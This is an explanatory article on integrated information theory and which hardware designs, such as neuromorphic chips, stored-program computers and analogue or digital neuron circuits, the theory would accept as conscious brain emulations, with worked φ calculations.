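# Hardware designs that integrated information theory would accept as conscious brain emulations

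## What integrated information theory asks of a physical system

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a scientific theory of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the first version in 2004, and he and his collaborators have revised it several times since. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it constrains its own states as one irreducible whole, regardless of what it computes or how intelligently it behaves.

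This has an odd consequence for brain emulations, which are artificial systems that reproduce a particular brain's activity from a detailed map of its neurons and connections. Two emulations of the same brain could give the same answers to every question, yet one could be conscious and the other not, because their hardware differs. IIT's proponents deny that a brain simulated on an ordinary computer would be conscious, but they leave open that a brain copied in other hardware could be. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the current version of the theory's procedure for judging a circuit, which determines what such hardware would have to be like.

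### From experience to circuits

IIT starts from experience and works towards physics. The existence of experience is beyond doubt, since doubting it is itself an experience. Tononi and his collaborators then look for properties that every conceivable experience must have. They exclude sound, because silent experiences are common, and a sense of self, because people can lose it in meditation or under drugs. They identify five such properties as the theory's axioms: every experience exists for the one who has it, is this particular one, is a single whole, has definite contents, and has a structure.

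Each axiom then becomes a postulate, a requirement on whatever physical thing supports the experience. "Physical" has a narrow meaning in IIT. It refers to cause-effect power, the ability of units to make a difference to other units and to be made different by them. For a piece of hardware the five postulates come to this:

- Intrinsicality: the system must make a difference to itself, so a bank of lamps that changes only what a viewer sees contributes nothing, while gates that feed back into one another may qualify.
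- Information: the present state must favour a specific previous state and a specific next state, which rules out a circuit whose outputs are random whatever its inputs.
- Integration: the system must do this as a whole that no cut leaves unharmed, so two chips on one board with no signals between them are two systems.
- Exclusion: the system must have definite borders, so if a processor and the same processor plus its memory both look integrated, only the more integrated of the two counts.
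- Composition: subsets of units must have causes and effects of their own, as when two gates jointly switch on a third that neither could switch on alone.

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axiom to postulate as an inference to a good explanation, so the postulates do not follow deductively from the axioms. They say the theory could turn out wrong if, among other things, the axioms or their translation into postulates are unsound or not unique. Someone who accepts that experience is unified, but sees no reason why its physical basis must resist being cut into parts in this particular sense, can reject every verdict that follows.

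### The procedure, step by step

The analyst begins with a list of units. A unit is a physical element with at least two states that somebody can set and observe, such as a neuron or a logic gate. Time advances in discrete steps. The analyst then picks a candidate set of units and treats everything outside it as background conditions, which influence the set. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) gives the supply of oxygenated blood as a likely example for the brain. A chip's supply voltage would presumably play the same role.

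The next requirement is a transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state the system can be put in. To fill it in, the experimenter has to force the system into every possible state, including states it never enters on its own, and record what follows. A system of n two-state units has 2^n states, so ten units need 1,024 rows. IIT uses only this table, so the hardware's material and the program it runs matter only through their effect on the entries.

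The analyst uses the table to find the next state that the present state most strongly favours. The score for each possible next state is its probability multiplied by the logarithm of that probability's ratio to chance, in units called intrinsic bits, or ibits. The same search backwards in time finds the favoured cause. Noise lowers the score in two ways, because it reduces both the probability and its margin over chance.

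Then the cutting begins. A partition divides the units into two or more parts and cuts each part's inputs, its outputs or both. To cut a connection is to replace its signal with noise, as though the receiving unit now listened to a coin toss. On the effect side the damage done by a partition θ is

φe(θ) = p(s′ | s) × log2 [ p(s′ | s) / pθ(s′ | s) ]

where s is the present state, s′ the favoured next state, p the probability in the intact system and pθ the probability after the cut. On the cause side, with c′ as the favoured previous state, it is

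φc(θ) = p←(c′ | s) × log2 [ p(s | c′) / pθ(s | c′) ]

Here p← is the probability that c′ came before s, which Bayes' rule supplies on the assumption that all previous states were equally likely to begin with. In both formulas a negative logarithm counts as zero. System integrated information is the smaller of the two values at the partition that matters least:

φs = min [ φc(θ*), φe(θ*) ]

To find θ*, the analyst divides each partition's damage by the largest number of connections that a partition of that shape could sever, and picks the partition with the lowest ratio. Without this correction, cutting off a single unit would tend to appear least damaging simply because it severs few connections, and a real weak connection between two large halves could be missed. If partitions tie, the one with the most damage before division sets the value.

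Calculating φs for one set of units does not show whether IIT counts that set as conscious, because an overlapping set may have a higher value. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues use as an illustration, the full trio has a φs of 0.13, two of its units have 0.17 as a pair, and one unit of that pair has 0.04 alone. The pair is a complex, a set whose φs is higher than that of any overlapping set. The trio is integrated but is not a complex, so according to IIT it is not conscious. The analyst then sets the pair aside, searches the remaining units for the next complex, and repeats the process. The comparison also covers different grains of description, so a group of small parts may, under certain conditions, count as one larger unit.

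The last step, unfolding, applies only to a complex. The analyst goes through every subset of its units and works out how that subset alone constrains the past and future of units inside the complex. A subset with an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect gives a distinction. A relation exists where the causes or effects of distinctions share the same units in the same states. Distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with the experience. Each distinction and relation has its own φ value, and these values sum to Φ, the theory's measure of how much consciousness there is.

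φs and Φ can diverge widely. Albantakis and colleagues calculated both for several six-unit networks. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbour was a complex with a φs of 1.74 ibits, but its structure had only single-unit distinctions, few relations and a Φ of 7.65. A lattice of units with varied, overlapping connections had 27 of a possible 63 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

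Silent units matter too, provided they could have been active. In a five-unit network, Φ was 22.26 with the fifth unit on and somewhat lower with it off. When the researchers froze that unit off, so that nothing could switch it on, it was no longer part of the complex and Φ dropped to 3.35, even though the network's momentary activity was the same as when the unit was merely off. By this reasoning, an idle neuron circuit on a chip can contribute to experience only if it is able to switch on.

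### Two units worked by hand

Suppose two binary units, A and B, each copy the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, then one step later A is certain to be off and B on, so p(s′ | s) = 1.

If the connection from B to A is cut, A's next state becomes random, with equal odds of either value, while B still copies A correctly. The probability of the right next state falls from 1 to 0.5, so the loss is 1 × log2(1/0.5) = 1 ibit. Cutting only the other connection also loses 1 ibit. Cutting both lowers the probability to 0.25, a loss of 2 ibits. The losses are the same on the cause side, since every state of this loop has exactly one predecessor.

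The least damaging partition is the one with the smallest value after dividing by the number of connections at stake. One cut gives 1/1 and two cuts give 2/2, so they tie. The tie goes to the partition with the larger value before division, so φs = 2 ibits.

The six-unit ring illustrates that rule. Each unit copies its neighbour with probability 0.982, so all six copy correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Cutting the ring in two places then loses roughly 0.90 × 2 × log2(0.982/0.5), or about 1.75 ibits, which matches the published 1.74 to within rounding. A single cut would give half as much.

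The one-way chain lacks the connection from B to A. B still copies A, but A follows an outside input instead of B. A partition can therefore cut the direction from B to A without changing the probabilities, which gives log2(1) = 0 and φs = 0. Making the remaining connection more reliable or adding a million units downstream does not raise φs. Every purely feed-forward circuit has φs = 0 for the same reason. Yet, as Albantakis and colleagues point out, a feed-forward circuit can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any discrete circuit with feedback, so φs cannot be inferred from behaviour.

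The loop's score of 2 holds only under the 2023 formula. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a perfectly deterministic system has no alternatives from its own point of view, because only one next state is possible, and so it cannot make a difference to itself. They add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which on the effect side equals −log2 p(s′ | s), and cap φs at this value. For the perfect loop, the cap is −log2(1) = 0, so its score falls from 2 to 0.

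The pair scores above zero if its units are somewhat unreliable. If each unit copies correctly with probability q, the revised formula gives the smaller of 2q² log2(2q) and −2 log2(q), which peaks at about 0.75 ibits when q is near 0.77. If each unit miscopies once in a million steps, the pair scores only about three millionths of an ibit. Engineers make digital hardware as deterministic as they can, so individual gates would score near zero. A whole chip might not, because Mayner and colleagues note that a system may show more indeterminism at a coarser grain than at the level of its smallest parts. Because the formula has been revised, any φs value for a chip needs to be reported with the formula used to calculate it.

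### Three tests for an emulation

Neuromorphic chips are the obvious candidates. Their circuits follow the organisation of neurons and synapses, and usually communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, expect such hardware to favour integration because its causal interactions are spread out and avoid the central bottlenecks of ordinary computers. Their document is a research proposal, and they have yet to carry out the φs analysis of a neuromorphic model that it proposes. Whether a given chip lacks bottlenecks depends on how its designers wired it.

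One of three things to establish about any design is whether the hardware forms a single large complex. Two more of the six-unit networks show how it could fail to do so. One, in which all traffic passed through a central unit, broke into a pair and four single units. The other, in which three tightly coupled pairs had only weak links between them, broke into those pairs. The fragments still count as complexes, so the theory does not imply that such hardware contains nothing, but Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, call tiny complexes like these "ontological dust" and do not regard them as conscious in any meaningful sense.

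If there is a large complex, it must also contain the emulated neurons, and exclusion could leave them out. In another of the six-unit networks, the whole set had a φs of 0.15, but four of its units had a φs of 0.27 by themselves, so the other two were excluded. On a chip, the complex might lie in the circuitry that routes spikes, and the circuits that stand for neurons would then be only background conditions.

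Finally, the system's cause-effect structure must resemble the brain's, which matching the brain's activity does not guarantee. Albantakis and colleagues compared three circuits of three units each. All three count eight coins and then open a gate, and they run through equivalent cycles of eight internal states. The first had a φs of 2 and a Φ of 21.01. The second had the same φs but a much sparser structure, with a Φ of 3.64. The third had a φs of 0 and split into three small complexes. If IIT is right, the first two circuits would therefore differ in experience, even though they do the same job with the same number of units and the same φs.

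Marshall and colleagues list three possible outcomes for a neuromorphic system that simulates some target. It may have no meaningful cause-effect structure, and so fail the first test. It may have a rich structure unrelated to the target, and so pass the first test but fail the second or third. Or it may have a rich structure that matches the target's, and so pass all three. In the second case, the hardware would be conscious according to IIT, but its experience would have nothing to do with the person whose brain it was emulating.

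The third test is also the least developed. A fair comparison must not depend on how the units are labelled, and Marshall and colleagues have yet to build such a measure. They propose trying every relabelling and keeping the closest match. Nor has anyone unfolded the structure of a human brain. A complex of n units can have up to 2^n − 1 distinctions and up to 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations, so full calculations are feasible for only a handful of units. Tononi and Boly instead describe the anatomy they expect, a dense lattice of specialised units mainly in the posterior and central parts of the cortex. For real chips, the tests therefore work mostly by elimination. One looks for one-way paths, bottlenecks and weak links between parts, then checks whether what remains is wired anything like that lattice.

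### The theory's standing

Neuroscientists disagree sharply about whether IIT deserves this much trust. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* an adversarial test of IIT and a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. Proponents of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. The teams recorded brain activity from 256 people looking at images. Posterior areas carried information about what people saw, and some kept responding for as long as an image stayed on the screen, much as IIT's proponents had predicted. But the sustained synchronisation they had predicted within posterior cortex did not appear, and important predictions of the rival theory also failed. The same year a large group of researchers, signing as IIT-Concerned, argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied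 in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, arguing that the dispute is between two paradigms, one that starts from experience and one that looks for consciousness in functions and computations. Defenders also point to practical successes. Marshall and colleagues cite the perturbational complexity index, a clinical measure that distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients by stimulating the brain magnetically and recording its electrical response. They credit IIT with predicting the balance of integration and differentiation that the index tracks. But they concede that the shortcut formulas researchers use in place of φs cannot reliably test the theory. The critics' objection is stronger for hardware than for brains, because a conscious emulation and an unconscious one would give identical reports, so we could not tell them apart by interviewing the machine.

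## Why a stored-program computer simulating a brain fails the test

An ordinary computer is a stored-program machine, which keeps both instructions and data in memory. Its processor fetches them, carries out the instructions and writes the results back. The rule that feed-forward circuits score zero does not rule out computers, because they contain feedback through memory, where what the processor writes affects what it reads later. IIT's proponents needed a separate argument, and for about ten years they had only a conjecture.

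Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, compared an integrated network only with a feed-forward imitation of it, not with a computer. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, considered a computer that simulates a brain down to its synapses. They argued that simulated neurons have no causal power of their own, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the machine that runs it. The comparison holds only if consciousness is like mass rather than arithmetic, since a simulated calculator really does add. Tononi and Koch accepted, however, that the computer itself is as real as a brain, so its transistors must be analyzed separately. They wrote only that "we suspect" the machine would break down into many small complexes. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) still called this outcome only likely.

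### The 117-unit computer

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) tests the conjecture by calculation. It models a small target system and a basic stored-program computer that simulates it, both made of two-state units.

The target has four units, P, Q, R and S. Its transition table has 16 rows, one for each state the four can be in. The computer has 117 units, and Marshall and colleagues describe its working as follows:

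1. Data registers hold the simulated state, with the units P′, Q′, R′ and S′ standing for the target's four.
2. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table.
3. A multiplexer, a switch that selects among many inputs, combines the simulated state with the table to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold that result until the clock lets the data registers take it over.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one update of the target. The simulated state stays the same during those eight updates, then changes to the target's next state. Apart from speed, the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

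The computer and the target system it simulates have very different causal structures. The target's four units form a single complex with many distinctions and relations, and its Φ is high for such a small system. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and splits into 24 complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. Since complexes cannot overlap, they average fewer than five units each. Even the six-unit copying ring has a higher Φ than any of them. The result holds across the system's states.

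The whole machine's score of zero is the weaker part of this evidence. A brain taken together with a sensory nerve that only feeds into it would also score zero, because the brain sends nothing back to the nerve, but that set would still contain a large complex. The stronger evidence against the computer is that a search through its subsets found nothing better than these fragments.

Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a second system, in case the result depended on the first. The new target, with units W, X, Y and Z, was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a local rule. It follows Rule 110, under which, as Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, an off cell turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on, and an on cell turns off if both its neighbours are on. The new target's cause-effect structure was very different from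 the first target's, but the computer's structures remained small and stereotyped even though it was now carrying out a different function. Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation, because systems with the same function can have different structures, and systems with different functions can have similar ones.

Cook showed that an infinite row of cells following Rule 110 can emulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Four cells cannot do that, but the infinite row shows that a system can run any program without a central processor. Under IIT, then, a stored-program computer fails the test because of how its processor is wired, not because it is general-purpose.

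The calculation predates the formula that Mayner and colleagues published in 2025, which caps φs at zero for a perfectly deterministic system. The revised formula can only lower a score, so the computer would still score zero. But the target is deterministic too, so it would also score zero at the level of its four units. Restoring the difference between their scores would require repeating the calculation with units that sometimes err. Marshall and colleagues plan to build controlled randomness into both the target and the simulator when they turn to neuromorphic hardware.

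### Faults in the wiring

The formula and the computer's layout together explain why the machine breaks up. They suggest five faults that a better design would have to avoid:

- Parts that drive the rest but receive nothing back. A clock is usually one, and so is a program that stays fixed while it runs. Cutting the missing return path costs nothing, so any larger set that includes such a part has a φs of 0. This fault is fairly mild, because a complex can form among the other units and leave the part out.
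- Bottlenecks. Suppose two blocks of 50 gates influence each other through only one wire in each direction, and each wire ends at a single gate. Under the 2023 formula, cutting one wire loses at most 1 ibit. IIT divides that loss by 2,500, the number of connections that could have run from one block to the other, so either this cut or one with an even lower ratio sets the value. If it is this cut, the hundred gates together score at most 1 ibit, less than the 2 ibits of two gates that merely copy each other.
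- Memory that other units rarely influence or read. While P′ waits for the clock, no other unit can change it. Reading is just as restricted, because a multiplexer passes on only the stored bits that it currently selects. Flipping any other bit makes no difference to the multiplexer's next state. If that bit has no other outgoing wire, a partition can separate it from the rest at no cost.
- Narrow fan-in and fan-out, meaning that each gate has few inputs and drives few others. Tononi and Koch gave this as their reason for expecting computers to break up. It cannot be the whole reason, since each unit in the six-unit ring has one input and the ring is still a complex. Narrow connections do limit how far causes and effects can overlap, and so limit Φ. The six-unit lattice, whose connections overlap, had a far higher Φ than the ring.
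- One circuit that does the work of many units. The same multiplexer works out the next states of P, Q, R and S, and P′ never acts on Q′ directly. No separate piece of hardware has the causes and effects that P has in the target. A machine with this fault could contain a large complex and still fail to reproduce the target's structure.

Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails when it is described more coarsely, with blocks of gates treated as single units and several updates as one step. They explain that, under IIT's rules for such groupings, the groups that qualify as units do not match the simulated units, and the bottlenecks remain.

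Bottlenecks also made the calculation possible. A system of 117 two-state units has about 1.7 × 10^35 states, far too many to list, but Marshall and colleagues say that structural constraints such as bottlenecks allow shortcuts. A neuromorphic design without bottlenecks would need the full search, so the more promising a design is by these standards, the harder it is to confirm that it forms a large complex.

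### From 117 units to real processors

Marshall and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on size. In principle, one can extend the same computer until it simulates any target to any precision, and the features that break it up will persist. Nobody has calculated φs for the larger versions, so the argument rests on how the machine is built. It is convincing as long as the larger machine has the same layout.

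A practical brain simulator would have a somewhat different layout because no machine could store a complete transition table for a brain. Such a table would have about a trillion rows for just 40 two-state neurons. Simulators instead calculate each neuron's next state from equations, using arithmetic circuits that read from and write to memory. In an ordinary processor, those circuits also serve many neurons in turn and reach memory through shared channels. The faults therefore probably carry over, but this is an inference from the design.

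Engineers test central processors, graphics processors and similar chips before and after manufacture to make sure that the hardware evolves exactly as its computational description specifies (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2024). A model made of ideal logic gates is therefore a fair description of a real processor at that level, which supports the extrapolation. Such a model is less likely to omit an important physical interaction than a similar model of a brain.

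Modern processors, however, have structures that the 117-unit machine lacks, including several cores, caches that keep copies of recently used data, and pipelines that work on many instructions at once. Graphics processors also have thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. Some of these parts contain dense local feedback and could form larger complexes than any that Findlay and colleagues found. Nobody can check this with an exact search, because the chips have billions of transistors.

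Marshall and colleagues claim that standard digital architectures do not support a high-Φ complex and so are not conscious, however sophisticated their functions. They also make a weaker claim, that computers are not conscious in virtue of what they do, while it "remains to be studied" whether they could be conscious in virtue of what they are. The published calculation supports the weaker claim much better than the first.

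For brain emulation, the weaker claim is nearly enough. If a processor contained a large complex, the structure of that complex would depend mainly on how engineers had wired the caches and pipelines. A program can alter the states of the units, which IIT takes into account, but it cannot rewire the chip. The same circuits would be at work whether the machine was simulating a brain or sorting a mailing list, so there would be no reason to expect the complex's structure to match the brain's. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour without replicating our experience, though they are more cautious about the brain, adding "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

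### Chalmers's question

In 2024 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on the social network X why, according to IIT, a von Neumann machine could not be conscious. A von Neumann machine is the standard stored-program computer, in which a processor exchanges instructions and data with a separate memory.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the question. IIT describes a system's causal structure as a probabilistic automaton, a set of states with a probability for each transition between them. Some of these automata have a Φ above zero, and a von Neumann machine can implement any of them. Under IIT, the analyst must also search all subsystems and levels of description for the most integrated one. The analyst should then find the implemented automaton, with the same Φ as the original.

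Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level of description because underlying components, such as the serial processor, mediate everything that happens in the simulated system. This states the verdict that Chalmers wanted explained without showing why mediation should matter. Molecules mediate everything that neurons do, yet IIT's proponents do not think this disqualifies neurons.

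A computer is usually said to implement an automaton if its states can be mapped to the automaton's states so that the transitions match, including those that would have followed from other states. IIT also considers which physical parts constrain which others. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi analysed small systems that cycle through all their possible states and have equivalent global dynamics, but differ in how their subsets specify causes and effects. The coin counters of Albantakis and colleagues differed in Φ for the same reason, so matching the automaton's transitions is not enough to match its Φ.

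To find the four-unit target's P, Q, R and S in the computer's hardware at a coarser level, the analyst would have to assign each unit its own group of gates. P′ would go into P's group, but the multiplexer and the stored table serve all four units. Assigning them to P would leave the other three without the machinery that updates them, while assigning them to none would leave four groups that can only store values. In a brain, however, each neuron has its own membrane and synapses, and the molecules that mediate its activity belong mostly to that neuron. Mediation by smaller parts is therefore a problem when all the units share those parts, but not when each unit has its own.

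Chalmers could still object to the claim that a stored-program computer must fail the test. Findlay and colleagues analysed one computer with two targets, and the argument about shared circuitry is informal. Neither proves that every von Neumann machine lacks a large complex at every level of description. The answer also depends on IIT's rules about which groups of parts can count as a unit. If those rules allowed any group whose states tracked those of a simulated neuron, Chalmers's automaton might still be present in the hardware.

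## When a circuit of many transistors counts as one neuron

A neuron circuit on a chip can contain from a handful to many thousands of transistors. If IIT counted each transistor as a unit, even a chip with one circuit for every neuron in a brain would have the cause-effect structure of a transistor network, which would have little in common with the brain's. The chip can match the brain only if each circuit counts as one unit. IIT allows this under certain conditions, which also determine whether groups of gates in an ordinary computer could count as simulated neurons, a question that the answer to Chalmers left open.

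### Why a system has only one grain

Grain means the size of the units and the length of the time step. For the brain, Albantakis and colleagues list candidate units from whole regions down to neurons, molecules and quarks, with time steps from minutes to microseconds. In principle, an analyst could calculate φs for every combination. The exclusion postulate requires a system to have definite units as well as definite borders, so only one combination can be right. Under IIT, the right one has the highest φs. One complex may still contain units of different sizes.

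The motive is to avoid counting the same causal power twice. When one neuron makes another fire, its molecules produce that effect, so adding their effects to the neuron's would count one event twice. An experience therefore changes only when one of the units changes state at its own grain. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with minicolumns, narrow vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. If minicolumns were the brain's units, the time step might be about 30 milliseconds. A shift in the timing of some spikes that left every minicolumn in the same state would then change the brain but not the experience.

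Nobody knows the brain's true grain, and the minicolumn is only an assumption. If it is the minicolumn, an emulation's neuron circuits would be components of larger units, and the chip would have to reproduce those larger units correctly.

A coarse grain can have a higher φs than a finer one because φs depends on how reliably and selectively one state leads to another. Small parts are often noisy, and many of their joint states may have the same outcome, so it is hard to infer the previous state from the present one. Grouping the parts can merge those joint states into one state with a clear cause and effect.

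### From averages to black boxes

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi first showed in 2013 that a coarse description can have more causal power than a fine one. They used effective information, which measures how much a system's mechanisms constrain its past and future states. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to integrated information. Both papers used coarse-graining, in which a group's state depends only on the average state of its members. For example, a coarse-graining could count a group of two parts as "on" when both are on and "off" otherwise. It could not make the group's state depend on the second part alone, because that would treat the parts differently.

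Averaging suits groups of similar parts, but the parts of a neuron or a neuron circuit do different jobs. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) therefore added a second method, black-boxing. A black box takes its state from one output part at the end of a fixed number of small time steps. The paper sets four conditions: a box must have an input, an output and at least two states; its inner parts must stay hidden from other boxes; every part must contribute to the output; and no part may belong to two boxes.

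One of their examples has three XOR gates, each of which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Every signal between gates passes through a copying element that delays it by one step, for nine parts in all. With each part treated as a separate unit, Φ was 0.25. When the researchers boxed each XOR gate with its two copying elements and doubled the time step, Φ rose to 1.875. A single copying element cannot determine the next state of its XOR gate, which also depends on the other input, but two boxes together determine the state of the third.

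Grouping gates into larger units does not always increase Φ. In a network of 55 NOR gates, Φ was 0.453 when each gate was treated as a unit, 0.080 when the gates were grouped into 20 boxes, and 2.333 when they were grouped into five boxes of 11. Most other groupings had a Φ of zero. These values come from the 2014 version of the theory, which defined Φ differently, so they are not comparable with the 2023 values.

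The nearest published case to an artificial neuron is a simulated agent that catches or avoids falling blocks. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) built the agent's small neural network from 72 logic gates. Each of the three internal neurons and two motor neurons was a black box of 10 to 17 gates, which together took four small time steps to carry out the neuron's function. Under the 2014 version of the theory, Φ was higher for the network of neurons than for the network of gates.

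### The current rules for a unit

The 2018 method tested only the whole system for irreducibility. It cut connections between the smallest parts, often through the boxes that were supposed to be the system's units. The 2026 paper, first released as a preprint in 2024, instead requires each unit to pass its own test.

In this account the analyst builds a unit from a set of small parts, a number of small time steps, and a mapping that turns the parts' recent history into the unit's state. The unit may also have a share of the background, meaning parts outside the system that carry the unit's effects to other units. Its direct constituents can be the smallest parts or intermediate groups that have already passed the test. The criteria are:

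- Two states: the mapping must turn every possible history into either "on" or "off". With more states, causal power that belongs to the inner parts would leak into the unit.
- Irreducibility: φs(v) > 0, where v is the present state of the unit's constituents, treated as a system.
- Maximality within: φs(v) > φs(v′) for every other valid system v′ that the analyst could build from the same parts and the same share of the background, with a time step no longer than the unit's own.
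- No sharing: for any two units J and K, (U_J ∪ W_J) ∩ (U_K ∪ W_K) = ∅, where U is a unit's smallest parts and W its share of the background.

The complex as a whole must have a higher φs than any overlapping system at any grain, but a unit within it does not have to score higher than the larger sets that contain it. If several mappings are possible, the correct one gives the complex the highest φs. For two parts and one time step there are 14 possible mappings, because four joint states can be divided between "on" and "off" in 16 ways, and two of those give all four states the same label.

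Marshall and colleagues illustrate the test with four noisy units arranged in a square, each of which responds strongly to its horizontal neighbour. With no vertical connections, each unit has a φs of 0.024 by itself and each vertical pair has 0, so a vertical pair cannot count as a single unit. A very weak vertical connection raises the pair's φs to 0.005, but this is still less than either member has alone, so the pair still doesn't qualify. It qualifies only when the vertical connection is strong.

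The test also appears to disqualify some of the earlier black boxes, though this is an inference from the published wiring. In the XOR example, two copying elements feed a gate and receive nothing back from inside the box, so the box has a φs of zero by itself. The gates in the simulated agent's neurons were also connected in a largely feed-forward way, and the internal neurons had no loops. This matters for chips because a circuit can compute exactly what a neuron computes and still not count as one unit. The black boxes in the 2026 paper do have internal feedback. Two boxes of four parts each reached a φs of 1.118 together, against 0.135 for the best set of single parts.

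### Two parts that become one unit

The smallest example in *Intrinsic units* has two parts, A and B, both off at the start. If both are on, each stays on with probability 0.95. Otherwise each is on at the next step with probability 0.05, or 0.06 if it is off while its neighbour is on. The pair has a φs of 0.005 and each part alone has 0, so the pair qualifies as a unit. The best mapping makes the unit "on" only when both parts are on.

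This coarse unit is far more predictable than its parts. When off, it stays off with probability 0.997. When on, it turns off with probability 0.0975. Starting from either state with equal odds, it would be off at the next step with probability 0.547. Given that it is off now, the probability that it was off before is 0.997/(0.997 + 0.0975), or 0.911. Its φs is then

0.911 × log2(0.997/0.547) ≈ 0.788

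which matches the published value and is more than 150 times the score of the pair at the fine grain.

However, the example fails under the revised formula. Mayner and colleagues reanalysed it with their cap on predictable systems and found that the coarse unit outscores the pair only if the baseline probability of turning on exceeds 0.096. The original example uses 0.05, which sets the cap at −log2(0.997), or about 0.004, slightly below the pair's 0.005. The same calculation overturns another of the 2026 examples, in which grouping four parts into two units raised φs from 0.044 to 1.004. The probability that both units stay off is 0.986, which caps their score at about 0.02, at least for the mapping the paper uses.

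This would be less of a problem in a large system. Noise in different units is independent in IIT's models, so the units' caps add up. A thousand units, each with a 0.997 probability of entering its favoured next state, would have a cap of about 4 ibits. But the small examples no longer show that grouping raises φs in general, and they will need to be recalculated.

### An analogue neuron

A typical analogue neuron circuit stores charge on a capacitor. Synapse circuits add currents to it, so its voltage is a running sum of the inputs, minus a leak. When the voltage crosses a threshold, an amplifier produces a pulse that discharges the capacitor, so the voltage and the firing control each other. Nobody appears to have calculated φs for such a circuit, so its status has to be inferred from its wiring.

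The two-state rule is easy to meet, since the circuit either fires or does not within a given time step. The exact voltage still influences when the circuit fires next, but according to IIT, a voltage change that leaves the unit's state the same does not alter the experience.

The circuit probably meets the irreducibility rule too. The capacitor, the amplifier and the transistor that resets the capacitor form a closed loop, so cutting any of them off changes what happens next. Analogue components also have some random noise, which the revised formula requires.

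Synapse circuits are different, because many of them deliver current and receive nothing back. Including one of these among the unit's constituents would reduce φs to zero, but it can still belong to the background of the neuron that sends the signal. When Marshall and colleagues calculate the effects of one unit on another, they keep a background part's inputs from its own unit and replace all its other inputs with noise. A synapse circuit that only one neuron drives therefore keeps all its inputs.

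Maximality within is the hardest criterion to judge. The amplifier often contains a few transistors with strong positive feedback, which sharpen the pulse. These may constrain one another more than they constrain the capacitor, and if they have a higher φs than the whole circuit, the circuit fails as the weakly connected vertical pair does. The analyst could then try treating those transistors as an intermediate unit and building the neuron from that unit and the remaining parts. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that hierarchies of this kind help large systems reach a high φs. Nobody has the numbers needed to determine whether a given neuron circuit has a hierarchy that works.

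The no-sharing rule is the easiest for this design to meet, provided that each neuron has its own capacitor and amplifier. Neurons may share a power supply, because a constant voltage does not carry signals from one neuron to another.

IIT's smallest parts have exactly two states each, but a voltage varies continuously. To apply any of these rules exactly, an analyst would also have to describe the capacitor's charge as a very large number of two-state parts.

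### A digital neuron

A digital neuron stores its voltage as a binary number. At each step the hardware fetches the number, adds the weights of any incoming spikes, compares the sum with a threshold, and either writes the sum back or resets it and sends a spike. Whether this circuit counts as one neuron under integrated information theory depends on whether each neuron has its own hardware for these operations.

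Suppose first that it does. The stored number goes to the adder and the result returns to storage, so the circuit has a loop. But binary addition runs mostly in one direction, because carries pass only from low digits to high ones. The high digits influence the low ones only through the comparison, which resets all the digits when the sum is large enough. A partition that cuts the path from high to low loses only what the reset contributes. The circuit might therefore score above zero, but it has a natural place to cut. The analogue circuit has no equivalent weak point, because its voltage is one quantity without digits.

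Determinism is a more serious obstacle. The revised formula gives perfectly reliable gates a φs of zero, so no group of them could meet the irreducibility rule. Less predictable behaviour at a coarser grain would not help, because every coarse unit must ultimately be built from a set of the smallest parts that has a φs above zero. A model made of ideal gates could therefore contain no coarse units. A real chip is physically noisy at some finer level, so it escapes this result, but only if the analysis starts there.

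Now suppose that many neurons take turns using one adder and one comparator. Engineers call this time-multiplexing, and it saves much chip area. The 117-unit computer's multiplexer served its simulated units in the same way, and the no-sharing rule makes the informal argument about it formal. The adder can be part of only one neuron. The others are left with only stored digits that do not act on one another, so each has a φs of zero and is not a unit.

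The rule still applies when the neurons take turns using the adder. A mapping may use different parts at different moments, but the unit's constituents stay fixed throughout its time step, and a step long enough for one neuron to update includes the adder's work for all the others. This is the firmest conclusion about these circuits because it follows from the rules and the layout, without any estimate of φs.

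### Why a computer cannot be redescribed as a network of neurons

A brain simulation on an ordinary processor is an extreme case of shared hardware. Chalmers's automaton might be present in it if the memory locations that store a simulated neuron's voltage counted as one unit for each neuron.

They do not, for the same reason as in the time-multiplexed circuit. The analyst also cannot solve the problem by leaving the processor out of every unit and treating it only as a channel between neurons. Under the rules on signals between units, the processor would still have to belong to one unit's share of the background, and it could then carry only that unit's effects. For all the other neurons, the analyst must replace the signals that pass through the processor with noise. Simulated neuron 5 might influence neuron 6, but neuron 6 could not influence neuron 5. Assigning the processor to no unit's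 share removes even that one-way influence.

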